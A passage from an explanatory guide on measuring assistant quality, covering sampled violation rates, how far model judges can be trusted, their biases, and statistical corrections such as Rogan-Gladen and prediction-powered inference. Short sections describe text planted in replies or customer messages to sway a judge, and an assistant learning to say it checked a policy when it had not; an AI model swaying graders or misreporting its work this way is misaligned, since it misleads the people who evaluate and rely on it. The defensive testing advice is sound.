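| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 |
| No score yet | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

If group *h* contains a share *W* of all views and has a violation rate *p*, the overall rate and the most efficient sample sizes are

$$p = \sum_h W_h\,p_h, \qquad n_h \propto W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

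The square root is largest where the outcome is most uncertain, so a high-risk view is much more likely to be sampled than a low-risk one. To correct for this, the team has to weight each group's violation rate by that group's share of all views, which here gives the correct average of 0.2%. Dividing the expected 24 violations by the 4,000 sampled views would give 0.6%, which is three times too high.

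In this example, the estimate's standard error is 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need nearly 6,900 views to match that. YouTube's daily samples add up to hundreds of thousands of views over a quarter, and the published rate for early 2021 was 0.18%, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points. YouTube revises the sample sizes daily, using each group's violation rate over the previous 90 days. A poor classifier would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it, because every group still gets a random sample.

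The shop can use its detector in the same way. Suppose staff have time to read 1,000 replies. They read all 147 flagged replies and find 47 violations, then read 853 of the other 9,853 at random and find none. With 95% confidence, the unread replies contain no more than about 35 further violations. That puts the month's rate between about 0.5% and 0.8%, a much narrower range than the 0.2% to 1.2% from 1,000 replies chosen at random. Staff should carefully check any violation found in the unflagged sample, because each reply there represents about 12 replies and a single violation would add about 12 to the estimated total.

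### When the rule or the grader changes

A violation rate can rise because a rule became stricter, even if behaviour stayed the same. In early 2025, YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling, which slightly increased the violative view rate, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Videos that had been acceptable now counted as violations, and YouTube had warned that its systems need time to learn to catch newly banned content.

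A new grader can have the same effect. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was starting to use AI to help measure how common violating content is, and that its next reports would reflect this. If the rates then change, readers won't be able to tell whether the content changed unless they know how the old and new methods grade the same content.

AI developers revise their tests often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists Claude Fable 5 at 96% on the self-harm conversations on claude.ai. The later card for Fable 5.1 lists Fable 5 at 100%, and Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to its evaluations. Comparing Fable 5's 96% from the old card with Fable 5.1's 94% from the new one would show a drop of two points, but the new card shows a drop of six. Neither drop is larger than the margins of error. OpenAI advises against comparing scores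 across system cards because its policies, graders and test cases change.

Strict grading, such as Anthropic's for single requests, helps reveal more kinds of problems, but the violation rate it produces isn't comparable with a lenient grader's.

The shop can separate a change in its standards from a change in the assistant's behaviour by grading some replies twice. Suppose it shortens the refund window from 30 days to 14 on 1 July, and violations in its monthly audit rise from 10 in June to 25 in July. Staff then regrade the July sample under the old rule and find 11. The assistant is therefore about as likely as before to allow refunds after day 30. Most of the increase comes from refunds between day 15 and day 30, which suggests that nobody updated its instructions. When the shop changes its judge instead of its rule, it can run both judges on the same 500 saved replies. If the old judge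 fails 20 and the new one fails 30, the new judge is stricter. Staff still have to read the replies on which the judges disagree to find out which judge is right.

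## How far can a model judge be trusted?

A model judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade replies. In the kettle case, the harness sends it the customer's message, the relevant facts, the assistant's reply and one question, such as whether the reply acknowledges that the kettle arrived broken. The prompt also specifies the answer's format, such as "pass" or "fail" with a sentence of explanation, so that a program can count the verdicts. For a win rate, the prompt contains two replies and the judge answers "A", "B" or "tie".

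Using models as judges became common after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, collected answers from six models, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with one another (81%).

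Those figures depend on which models the judge compares. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a small model not trained as an assistant. Agreement was about 70% when two models were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was far better. A shop comparing two prompts for the same assistant should expect agreement closer to 70%.

The same study described most of the faults that researchers still measure. *Position bias* is a tendency to favour a reply because of where it appears. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. *Length bias*, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer replies whether or not they are better. When the researchers padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in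 9%. *Self-preference* is a tendency to favour one's own output. The study had too little data to determine whether these judges had it.

People can also defer to a model judge. When someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. The reasoning may have covered something they had missed, or people may be easily persuaded. Either way, staff who check a judge should record their own verdicts before they see the judge's.

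### How much agreement is luck?

Cohen's kappa, which we used earlier to compare two members of staff, can also measure how much a judge agrees with staff beyond chance. Kappa is 0.58 for the shop's judge, which agreed with staff on 86 of 100 replies, and 0 for a judge that passes everything.

But kappa also depends on the share of replies that are good. If the assistant improves until 95 replies in 100 are good, as in the earlier example, the judge's kappa falls to 0.34 even though its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. A team that monitors kappa over time could mistake an improvement in the assistant for a fault in the judge.

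Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) recommend kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, as the main measure of a judge. Their June 2026 study, *Reliability without Validity*, covers 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgements on three benchmarks. MT-Bench is the set of questions and human votes from 2023, JudgeBench has pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. On MT-Bench, the better judges matched people about 85% of the time but had a kappa of only about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement and conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges tell answers apart.

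That explanation doesn't fit the numbers. MT-Bench allows three verdicts, and chance agreement is about one third, according to the paper. With 85% observed agreement, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. For kappa to be 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 71%.

The likely reason for the mismatch is that the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. We can work backwards from kappa to the observed agreement with ties included:

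$$p_o = \kappa(1-p_e) + p_e = 0.48 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.65$$

By this estimate, including ties lowers agreement from 85% to 65%, and correcting for chance lowers it further to 48%. Ties therefore account for 20 points of the 37-point drop, slightly more than half, though their share would be slightly less than half if chance agreement were above about 36%. The 2023 study supports the estimate, since GPT-4's agreement with people on the same benchmark was 85% without ties and 66% with them.

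A kappa of 0.48 is less worrying when compared with agreement between people. People in the 2023 study agreed with one another 63% of the time when ties counted, which is a kappa of about 0.45 by the same arithmetic. The judges therefore agree with people about as much as people agree with one another, though people often disagree on these questions. A team that reports both agreement and kappa should calculate them from the same cases.

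### Repeatable but wrong

*Test-retest reliability* is how closely a judge's grades match when it grades the same items again. It is easy to measure because it requires no labels, but a judge that always picked the first reply would score perfectly. The table shows results for seven of the judges in Norman and colleagues' study. All the results are from MT-Bench except those in the JudgeBench column. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when the order of the replies was swapped.

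| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias | Flip rate | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
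| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, also had the largest position bias of all 21. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as repeatable and had the second largest. At the other extreme, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a position bias of only 0.002, so knowing a judge's developer does little to predict its bias.

The scale of the position-bias figures is uncertain. The paper defines position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first reply wins, with every pair judged in both orders. By that definition, Qwen 3 8B's bias of 0.192 towards the first reply would mean that the first reply won 69% of comparisons. At least 38% of verdicts would have to change when the order was swapped, but the model's flip rate was 19%.

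The flip rate is easier to interpret than the bias score and can reveal a problem that the bias score misses. Minimax M2.7 had little overall bias towards either position, yet swapping the order of the replies changed its verdict on 18% of pairs. A judge may favour the first reply on some pairs and the second on others, and these preferences cancel out in the bias score. Minimax M2.7's verdicts were also the least repeatable, so some of those flips may have been random variation.

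A judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Part of this is noise, since fifth and seventeenth place on MT-Bench are only 3.5 points of kappa apart and the margin of error on each kappa is at least 3 points. But the benchmarks also measure different skills, because MT-Bench tests whether a judge picks the answer people prefer and JudgeBench tests whether it picks the correct one. Kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, so a judge that can recognize good writing may still be unable to spot a wrong calculation.

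The best judges have become much better at spotting errors. When *JudgeBench* (2024) introduced the benchmark, a judge built on GPT-4o picked the correct answer 57% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. In the 2026 study, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored about 96%. The two studies used different prompts, but GPT-4o scored only 67% in the later one.

These results may also understate what some judges can do. Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted built-in reasoning, the text some models generate before they answer, to keep the comparison fair and the answers short. Reasoning first could change a judge's biases as well as its score, so a team should test its judge with the settings it will use.

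#### Has position bias gone away?

Shi and colleagues, whose finding about close pairs is discussed under win rates, collected over 150,000 judgements from 15 judges and found that position bias varied strongly between judges and between tasks. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) had four models compare definitions from five English dictionaries and from the models themselves. Across 8,000 comparisons, the judges preferred the first definition 65.7% of the time. Order has the most influence when the two answers are nearly equal in quality, as competent definitions of the same word often are.

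The team still needs to swap the order of the replies, even though another paper called *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges and suggests that better training has removed it. It tested the judges on pairs of identical replies, which are an easy case. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues' judges also called identical answers a tie every time, but they showed strong position bias on answers that were merely similar. The shop's two versions will usually give similar replies.

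### Length and layout

Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, so length seemed to have almost no influence. They caution that they tested only one rubric.

Soumik tested length more directly and got a very different result. The test used 50 pairs of replies in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer reply minus the share where it preferred the shorter one, so zero means no bias. All five judges also appear in the other study.

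| Judge | Preference for the longer reply | Preference for formatted text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the small scores could be due to chance, but Llama's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's are too large for that. Pairs built to differ only in length can separate the effect of length from that of quality, which a correlation across ordinary answers can't do because longer answers are sometimes better and sometimes padded. When the longer reply was more complete, each of the five judges chose it at least 88% of the time.

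The second column shows a stronger bias. The two replies in each pair had the same content, but one used markdown, the symbols that many apps turn into headings, lists and bold text. Formatting can make text easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted reply 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

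If the shop's chat window shows plain text, customers will see stray asterisks instead of formatting, and a judge biased toward formatting would reward the version that produces more of them. The team can remove formatting from both replies before judging and check the layout separately. The length-controlled win rates described earlier correct for length after judging.

### When a judge prefers its own work

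In the dictionary study, self-preference reached 73.3 percentage points when a model judged its own definitions. But a model that prefers its own output isn't necessarily biased, since its output may be better. Suppose the shop moves its assistant from one model to another and uses the new model as the judge. If the judge and the staff both prefer the new model's replies 70% of the time, there is no sign of bias. If the judge prefers them 70% of the time but the staff are evenly split, the 20-point gap is a reason to replace the judge.

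*Beyond the Surface* (2025) made this kind of comparison with trusted reference verdicts and found that Qwen2.5-72B may have given its own answers high scores because they were good. Reference verdicts from people are expensive, though, so *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked for a way to do without them.

They collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 10. If two answers to the same question scored within a quarter of a point of each other, the researchers treated them as equally good. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers counted a preference only if the judge picked its own answer both times. To allow for judges that change their minds when the order changes,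 they also had each judge compare equally good answers by other models, with one chosen arbitrarily as the target. The bias is the difference between the two rates:

$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{baseline}}$$

Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers in these comparisons, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time and the arbitrary target 43.4% of the time, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer 19.3% of the time and the target 42.2% of the time, a bias of −0.229, which means it favoured other models' answers.

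A model with little bias towards its own answers can still be a poor judge. Llama 3.2 3B had no measurable self-preference, but on pairs whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart, it picked the better answer only 51% of the time. LongCat-Flash-Chat was right on 87% of these pairs, the best result of any model, but it also had the largest bias towards itself.

The method has two weaknesses. First, it relies on two other models to judge which answers are equal in quality. On deliberately difficult pairs, their classification matched that of human experts 79.8% of the time, so some pairs probably did have a better answer. Second, the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general preferences, although the paper says it does. Suppose a judge favours bullet points and writes with them. When it compares other models' answers, the arbitrarily chosen target is no more likely to have bullet points than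 its rival, so the preference cancels out. When it compares its own answer with a plainer one, the preference counts as bias towards itself.

A preference for familiar style may explain much of why judges favour their own models' replies. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tested eight models and suggests that judges favour text they would have been likely to generate themselves. If so, hiding which model wrote a reply won't help, and a judge may also favour replies from close relatives of its own model. Whether a judge recognizes its own output or just favours the style, the shop should choose one from a different model family than the assistant and compare its preferences with those of staff.

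### Irrelevant cues and persuasive text

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) found in *The Judge Who Never Admits* that judges' written explanations often leave out what changed the verdict, which limits their use as a check on it. They gave six judges 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative writing, with invented labels about the author or date, then swapped the labels without changing the text.

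Labelling one answer as new (2025) and the other as old (1950) had a large effect on judges' choices. With factual answers, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labelled new than when it was labelled old, and the date never appeared in its explanations. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on creative writing, and its explanations didn't include the date either. Two judges' explanations often did include the date for factual answers, but their choices still shifted by more than 30 points. Judges also favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as a human's, and a human's over an AI model's. *The Silent Judge*, by Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, had reported the same pattern in an earlier test of two judges.

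A date can be relevant to a factual question, because an answer from 1950 may be out of date. Using the date is much harder to justify when the judge can read both stories and only has to choose the better one. The models tested are mostly older, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the possible influence of dates is another reason for the shop to remove labels such as "new version" and anything else the judge doesn't need. A judge's explanation can help staff find a mistake, but it isn't reliable evidence of how the judge reached its verdict.

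The reply itself can also contain text that sways the judge. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, and recommends protecting against attempts to steer the verdict. Engineers may also encourage persuasive text unintentionally. If they repeatedly choose the prompt with the best judge scores, the assistant may end up often saying it has checked the policy, whether or not it has. A customer's message could also contain instructions that the judge follows by mistake.

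The judge's prompt should separate the material to grade from the instructions, although wording in that material can still sway the judge. Staff can test for this by taking replies that ought to fail, adding a sentence such as "I have checked this carefully", and seeing whether any verdict changes. For facts in the shop's records, a code check is safer because the reply's wording can't influence it.

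### When people disagree

So far, we have treated people's verdicts as the truth, but a question such as "Is this reply polite?" may have no single true verdict. One member of staff thinks a brief reply is efficient, another finds it curt, and a third thinks both views are reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a team makes people choose one verdict anyway and then tests a model judge against the majority verdict.

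An earlier version of the paper describes how the verdicts arise:

$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

Here *θ* gives the shares of people who, after careful thought, would accept only "pass", only "fail", or either. *E* describes slips of attention, *F* describes how people who would accept either verdict choose between them, and *O* is the distribution of verdicts that the team sees. Very different opinions can produce the same *O*. For example, 60% of staff might choose "pass" because 60% are sure the reply is polite and 40% are sure it isn't, or because everyone would accept either verdict and 60% happened to choose "pass".

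This can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Suppose the shop has 100 replies, and staff agree that 60 of them have one right verdict. For the other 40, they would accept either verdict but choose "pass" when they have to pick one.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches staff on the 60 clear replies | 50 | 60 |
| Matches staff on the 40 unclear replies | 40 | 10 |
| Agreement with staff's chosen verdicts | 90% | 70% |
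| Verdicts that staff would accept | 90% | 100% |

Judge A scores higher on the usual check, although it made ten real mistakes and judge B made none. In experiments with nine models and 11 rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen in the usual way performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by a method that allows for more than one reasonable verdict.

One recommendation is to ask staff to select every verdict they consider reasonable. For a pass-or-fail question, adding a third option, "could be either", gives the same information. The team still has to decide how unclear replies count towards the pass rate. It might fail a reply only if at least half of the staff consider "fail" reasonable, and set a much lower threshold for replies that may reveal someone's address. If many replies are unclear, the team should first try narrowing the question.

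### Which remedies help?

Researchers have tested several remedies, but on different judges and with different measures, so the sizes of the effects below aren't directly comparable.

| Remedy | Judge and measure | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step before the verdict | GPT-4, wrong maths answers accepted | 70% to 30% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Write a reference answer first, then grade against it | GPT-4, wrong maths answers accepted | 70% to 15% | Zheng and colleagues |
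| Add three example judgements to the prompt | GPT-4, same verdict in both orders | 65% to 77.5% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Swap the order and call a changed verdict a tie | Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreement with people | +4.7 points | Soumik |
| Reason step by step before the verdict | Claude Sonnet 4, agreement with people | +7.3 points | Soumik |
| Swap the order, reason, and score five general criteria | Claude Sonnet 4, agreement with people | +11.5 points | Soumik |
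| Compare the replies on one quality at a time | Four judges, self-preference | 31.5% lower on average | Yang and colleagues |

Reference answers had the largest effect, but the test used only ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems by itself and still accept a wrong answer after reading it. Giving it an independent solution made this less likely. The shop already does something similar in its cases by including the correct date, 9 March, in the question to the judge.

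Some of the gain from swapping the order may come from the extra ties, since MT-Bench contains pairs that people also called ties. Swapping also doubles the number of judgments, so it makes more sense for win rates than for pass/fail questions, where there is only one reply to grade.

The combined method helped some judges much more than others. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 7.5 points, to 71.0%, but the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o could have been chance. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same method, at about 15 times the cost of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A 1.5-point difference over 400 comparisons is too small to show which of the two is better, so Gemini 2.5 Flash seems the sensible choice for that task because it is cheaper.

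Breaking a judgement into parts has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better reply separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the winner. Self-preference fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, but by much less on average. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made self-preference slightly worse. In Soumik's study, none of the five statistically significant improvements came from a rubric alone. But that rubric used broad criteria such as clarity and completeness, which leave far more to the judge than a question about one date.

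#### Do several judges work better than one?

If nine judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be far more accurate than any one of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. Each had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority verdict of 100 people served as the truth. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

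$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where *φ̄* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The denominator is the same factor that reduced the value of similarly worded cases. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. However, a team needs human labels to identify the best judge. Without them, a panel is still better than picking a judge at random, since the average judge in the first test was right about 67.5% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items. The shop could therefore use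 disagreement between judges to decide which replies staff should read first, as long as they also read some of the unanimous ones.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, got better results from panels. Its 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they beat every individual judge. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. Adding a judge from a different family is therefore more useful than giving the same model another prompt.

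Combining judges can also reduce individual biases that point in different directions. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that some judges rated their own answers up to 90% higher than other judges did, while some rated theirs up to 38% lower. They trained a small model to adjust each judge's ratings towards the group's consensus. On 100 new questions, the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

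But the consensus keeps any bias that most of the judges share, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred formatted text, so a vote among them would usually favour the reply with asterisks. Their agreement would look reassuring, and the shop would discover the problem only by comparing their verdicts with people's.

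## How do you check a model judge and correct its scores?

Judges that agree with one another can all be wrong, so a team has to check its judge against verdicts from people, called labels. The team needs labels to provide examples for the judge's prompt, to find mistakes that a better prompt might fix, and to measure the mistakes that remain. Each purpose needs a separate set of labeled replies, because a judge usually does better on replies that shaped its prompt than on new ones.

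Suppose the refunds manager has graded 200 replies and found 120 good and 80 bad. The team divides them like this:

| Part | Replies | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10 | The judge's prompt quotes them, with the manager's verdicts and critiques |
| Development set | 90 | Engineers run the judge on them after every change to its prompt |
| Test set | 100 (60 good, 40 bad) | The team runs the judge on them once the prompt is final |

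If several customers asked nearly the same question, all the replies to it should go into the same part. Otherwise the test set will contain near copies of replies that the engineers have already studied.

Husain's guide on hamel.dev describes how this worked at Honeycomb, a company whose AI assistant turns plain-language requests into database queries. An in-house expert, Phillip Carter, graded queries and wrote critiques, and Husain put some of them into the judge's prompt. Carter and the judge then both graded more queries, and Husain revised the prompt where their grades differed. After three rounds, Carter and the judge agreed more than 90% of the time. While reading the judge's critiques, Carter also noticed inconsistencies in his own grading of unusual cases.

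About half of Honeycomb's queries were bad, so agreement was a reasonable measure. Agreement is misleading when most outputs are good, as it was with the shop's first judge. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but a judge that passed every answer would have been right about 81% of the time.

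The shop therefore reports two figures from its test set. The judge passes 54 of the 60 good replies, a sensitivity of 90% (Wilson interval 80% to 95%), and fails 28 of the 40 bad ones, a specificity of 70% (55% to 82%). Each question the judge answers needs its own pair of figures. If an engineer changes the judge's prompt because of a mistake it made on the test set, the team needs to label new replies for the next test.

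In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Yan recommends at least 200 labels, including 50 to 100 failures, with 75% for development and 25% for testing. Even if half of 200 labels are failures, the test set will have only about 25 of them. If a judge caught 18 of those, its specificity would be between 52% and 86%. A team that wants to correct its scores should keep more of its labels for the test.

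Failures can be hard to find. Yan collects them by running a weaker model, whose natural mistakes are more realistic than invented ones, and by grading replies that the judge has already flagged. The second method is fine for development but unsuitable for a test set, because staff who look for bad replies only among those the judge failed will miss every bad reply it passed, and its specificity will appear to be 100%. Bad replies for the test set should come from reading replies at random or from a source independent of the judge, such as complaints.

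### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

Once the team knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the judge's scores. Let *θ* be the true pass rate, *q*₁ the judge's sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. The judge passes a share *q*₁ of the good replies and wrongly passes a share 1 − *q*₀ of the bad ones, so its own pass rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

For the shop's judge, this is 0.3 + 0.6*θ*. Solving for *θ* gives the correction:

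$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges. The denominator is Youden's *J*, which is 0.6 here.

The shop's judge overstates true pass rates below 75% and understates those above. If it passes 70% of replies, the true rate is about 67%, and if it passes 76%, the true rate is about 77%. The judge shrinks every difference to 60% of its true size, so a 6-point rise in its pass rate means a real improvement of 10 points.

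This judge would pass only about 90% of replies even if all of them were good, so if it passed 93%, the formula would give an impossible 105%. That can happen by chance, but it can also mean the judge's error rates have changed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula also needs a judge that does better than guessing. The denominator is zero for a judge that guesses.

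### What more judged replies can buy

The corrected rate is uncertain because the team estimated all three numbers in the formula from samples. Lee and colleagues give its variance, where *n* is the number of replies that only the judge graded, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of good and bad replies in the test set:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

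If the judge passes 160 of 200 new replies, or 80%, the corrected rate is 83%, plus or minus 15 points. Treating the judge's verdicts as the truth would give 80%, plus or minus less than 6 points, which is far too narrow a range. For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend first adding a few imaginary passes and failures to each count, much as the Wilson interval does. In this example, their interval runs from 69% to almost 100%.

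Judged replies cost little, but the team soon stops gaining from them:

| Replies graded only by the judge | Margin with 60 good and 40 bad labels | Margin with 120 good and 80 bad |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±14.6 points | ±12.2 points |
| 2,000 | ±11.6 points | ±8.5 points |
| Unlimited | ±11.3 points | ±8.0 points |

Judging more replies reduces only the first term of the formula. The other two terms come from the human labels, and Choi and colleagues call what remains the "calibration floor".

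Staff could instead grade 100 random replies and ignore the judge. At a true rate of 83%, their margin would be about 7 points, which is better than 100 labels and unlimited judging can offer. Choi and colleagues give a ratio that tells a team which use of its labels is more efficient:

$$\eta = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,(q_0+q_1-1)^2}{\left[\theta\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)} + (1-\theta)\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}\right]^2}$$

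This is the number of labels that direct grading needs, divided by the number that calibrating the judge needs for the same precision. It assumes the judge can grade an unlimited number of outputs for free. For the shop it is 0.47, so using the judge takes about twice as many labels as direct grading.

Most of the judges Choi and colleagues tested had the same problem. Only six of the 56 pairings of a judge with the model it judged had a ratio above 1, and none did on a second set of questions with images. When the researchers included the cost of running the judge, each of those six pairings saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from about 9 cents for the best pairing to $21.55 for the worst.

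According to Lee and colleagues, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can't beat direct grading unless both are above about 85%. If both are 90%, it can beat direct grading only when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough to beat direct grading, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

These comparisons leave out the work of finding bad replies. If 17% of replies are bad, staff must read about 240 random ones to find 40 bad ones. Grading those 240 directly would give a margin of error of less than 5 points.

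The best mix of good and bad replies to label depends on whether the team needs the corrected rate or relies on individual verdicts. Most of the shop's replies are good, so an error in sensitivity affects the corrected rate more than an error in specificity. With 100 labels, the formula from Choi and colleagues gives about 77 good replies and 23 bad ones, and a simpler rule from Lee and colleagues gives about 70 and 30. Either would reduce the margin by only about half a point. But 23 bad replies are too few for a reliable estimate of how often the judge catches them, so a team that relies on individual verdicts should collect more, as Yan advises.

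### Prediction-powered inference

A team with a random sample of graded replies can combine both sources. *Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, starts with the judge's pass rate on the ungraded replies and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated the pass rate on the graded ones:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = p_{\text{ungraded}} - (p_{\text{graded}} - y_{\text{graded}})$$

Here *y* is the staff's pass rate. In the first example of a judge's errors, staff passed 80 of 100 replies and the judge passed 78. If those 100 replies were a random sample and the judge passes 80% of 200 others, the estimate is 80% + (80% − 78%), or 82%.

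A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the judge:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = y_{\text{graded}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{ungraded}} - p_{\text{graded}})$$

With *λ* = 0, the team ignores the judge, and with *λ* = 1, it uses ordinary PPI. The team chooses the *λ* that gives the smallest variance, about 0.37 in this example. Staff considered 72 of the 78 replies that the judge passed to be good, and 8 of the 22 that it failed. Applying those two proportions to all 300 replies gives the same estimate, 81%.

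| Method, with the same 100 labels and 200 other replies | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 80% | ±5.5 points, ignoring the judge's errors |
| Staff alone | 80% | ±7.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 83% | ±14.1 points |
| PPI | 82% | ±9.2 points |
| PPI++ | 81% | ±6.9 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction, unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ is more precise still, and in theory never worse than using the labels alone. The finding that only six of 56 pairings saved labels therefore applies to the Rogan-Gladen correction, and a judge that failed that test could still help a little through PPI++. With few labels, though, estimating *λ* adds uncertainty.

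Adding a judge's scores to human labels can help very little. Chen and colleagues estimated win rates from Chatbot Arena votes, using a random 10% of the votes (about 41 to 49 per pair of models) as labels. Their 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. The textbook formula gives a width of about 24 to 26 points for those labels alone, so the judges, whose *J* was only 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have added little or nothing.

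#### When the labelled replies aren't typical

PPI loses its advantage when the graded replies differ from the rest. The shop's test set has 40% bad replies because the team looked for failures. On that set, the judge passes 54 good and 12 bad replies, or 66%, while staff pass 60%. PPI would subtract this 6-point gap and correct the judge's 80% to 74%. But the judge overstates the pass rate when bad replies are common and understates it when they are rare, so the gap measured on one mix is wrong for another. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 83%, which is right if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets.

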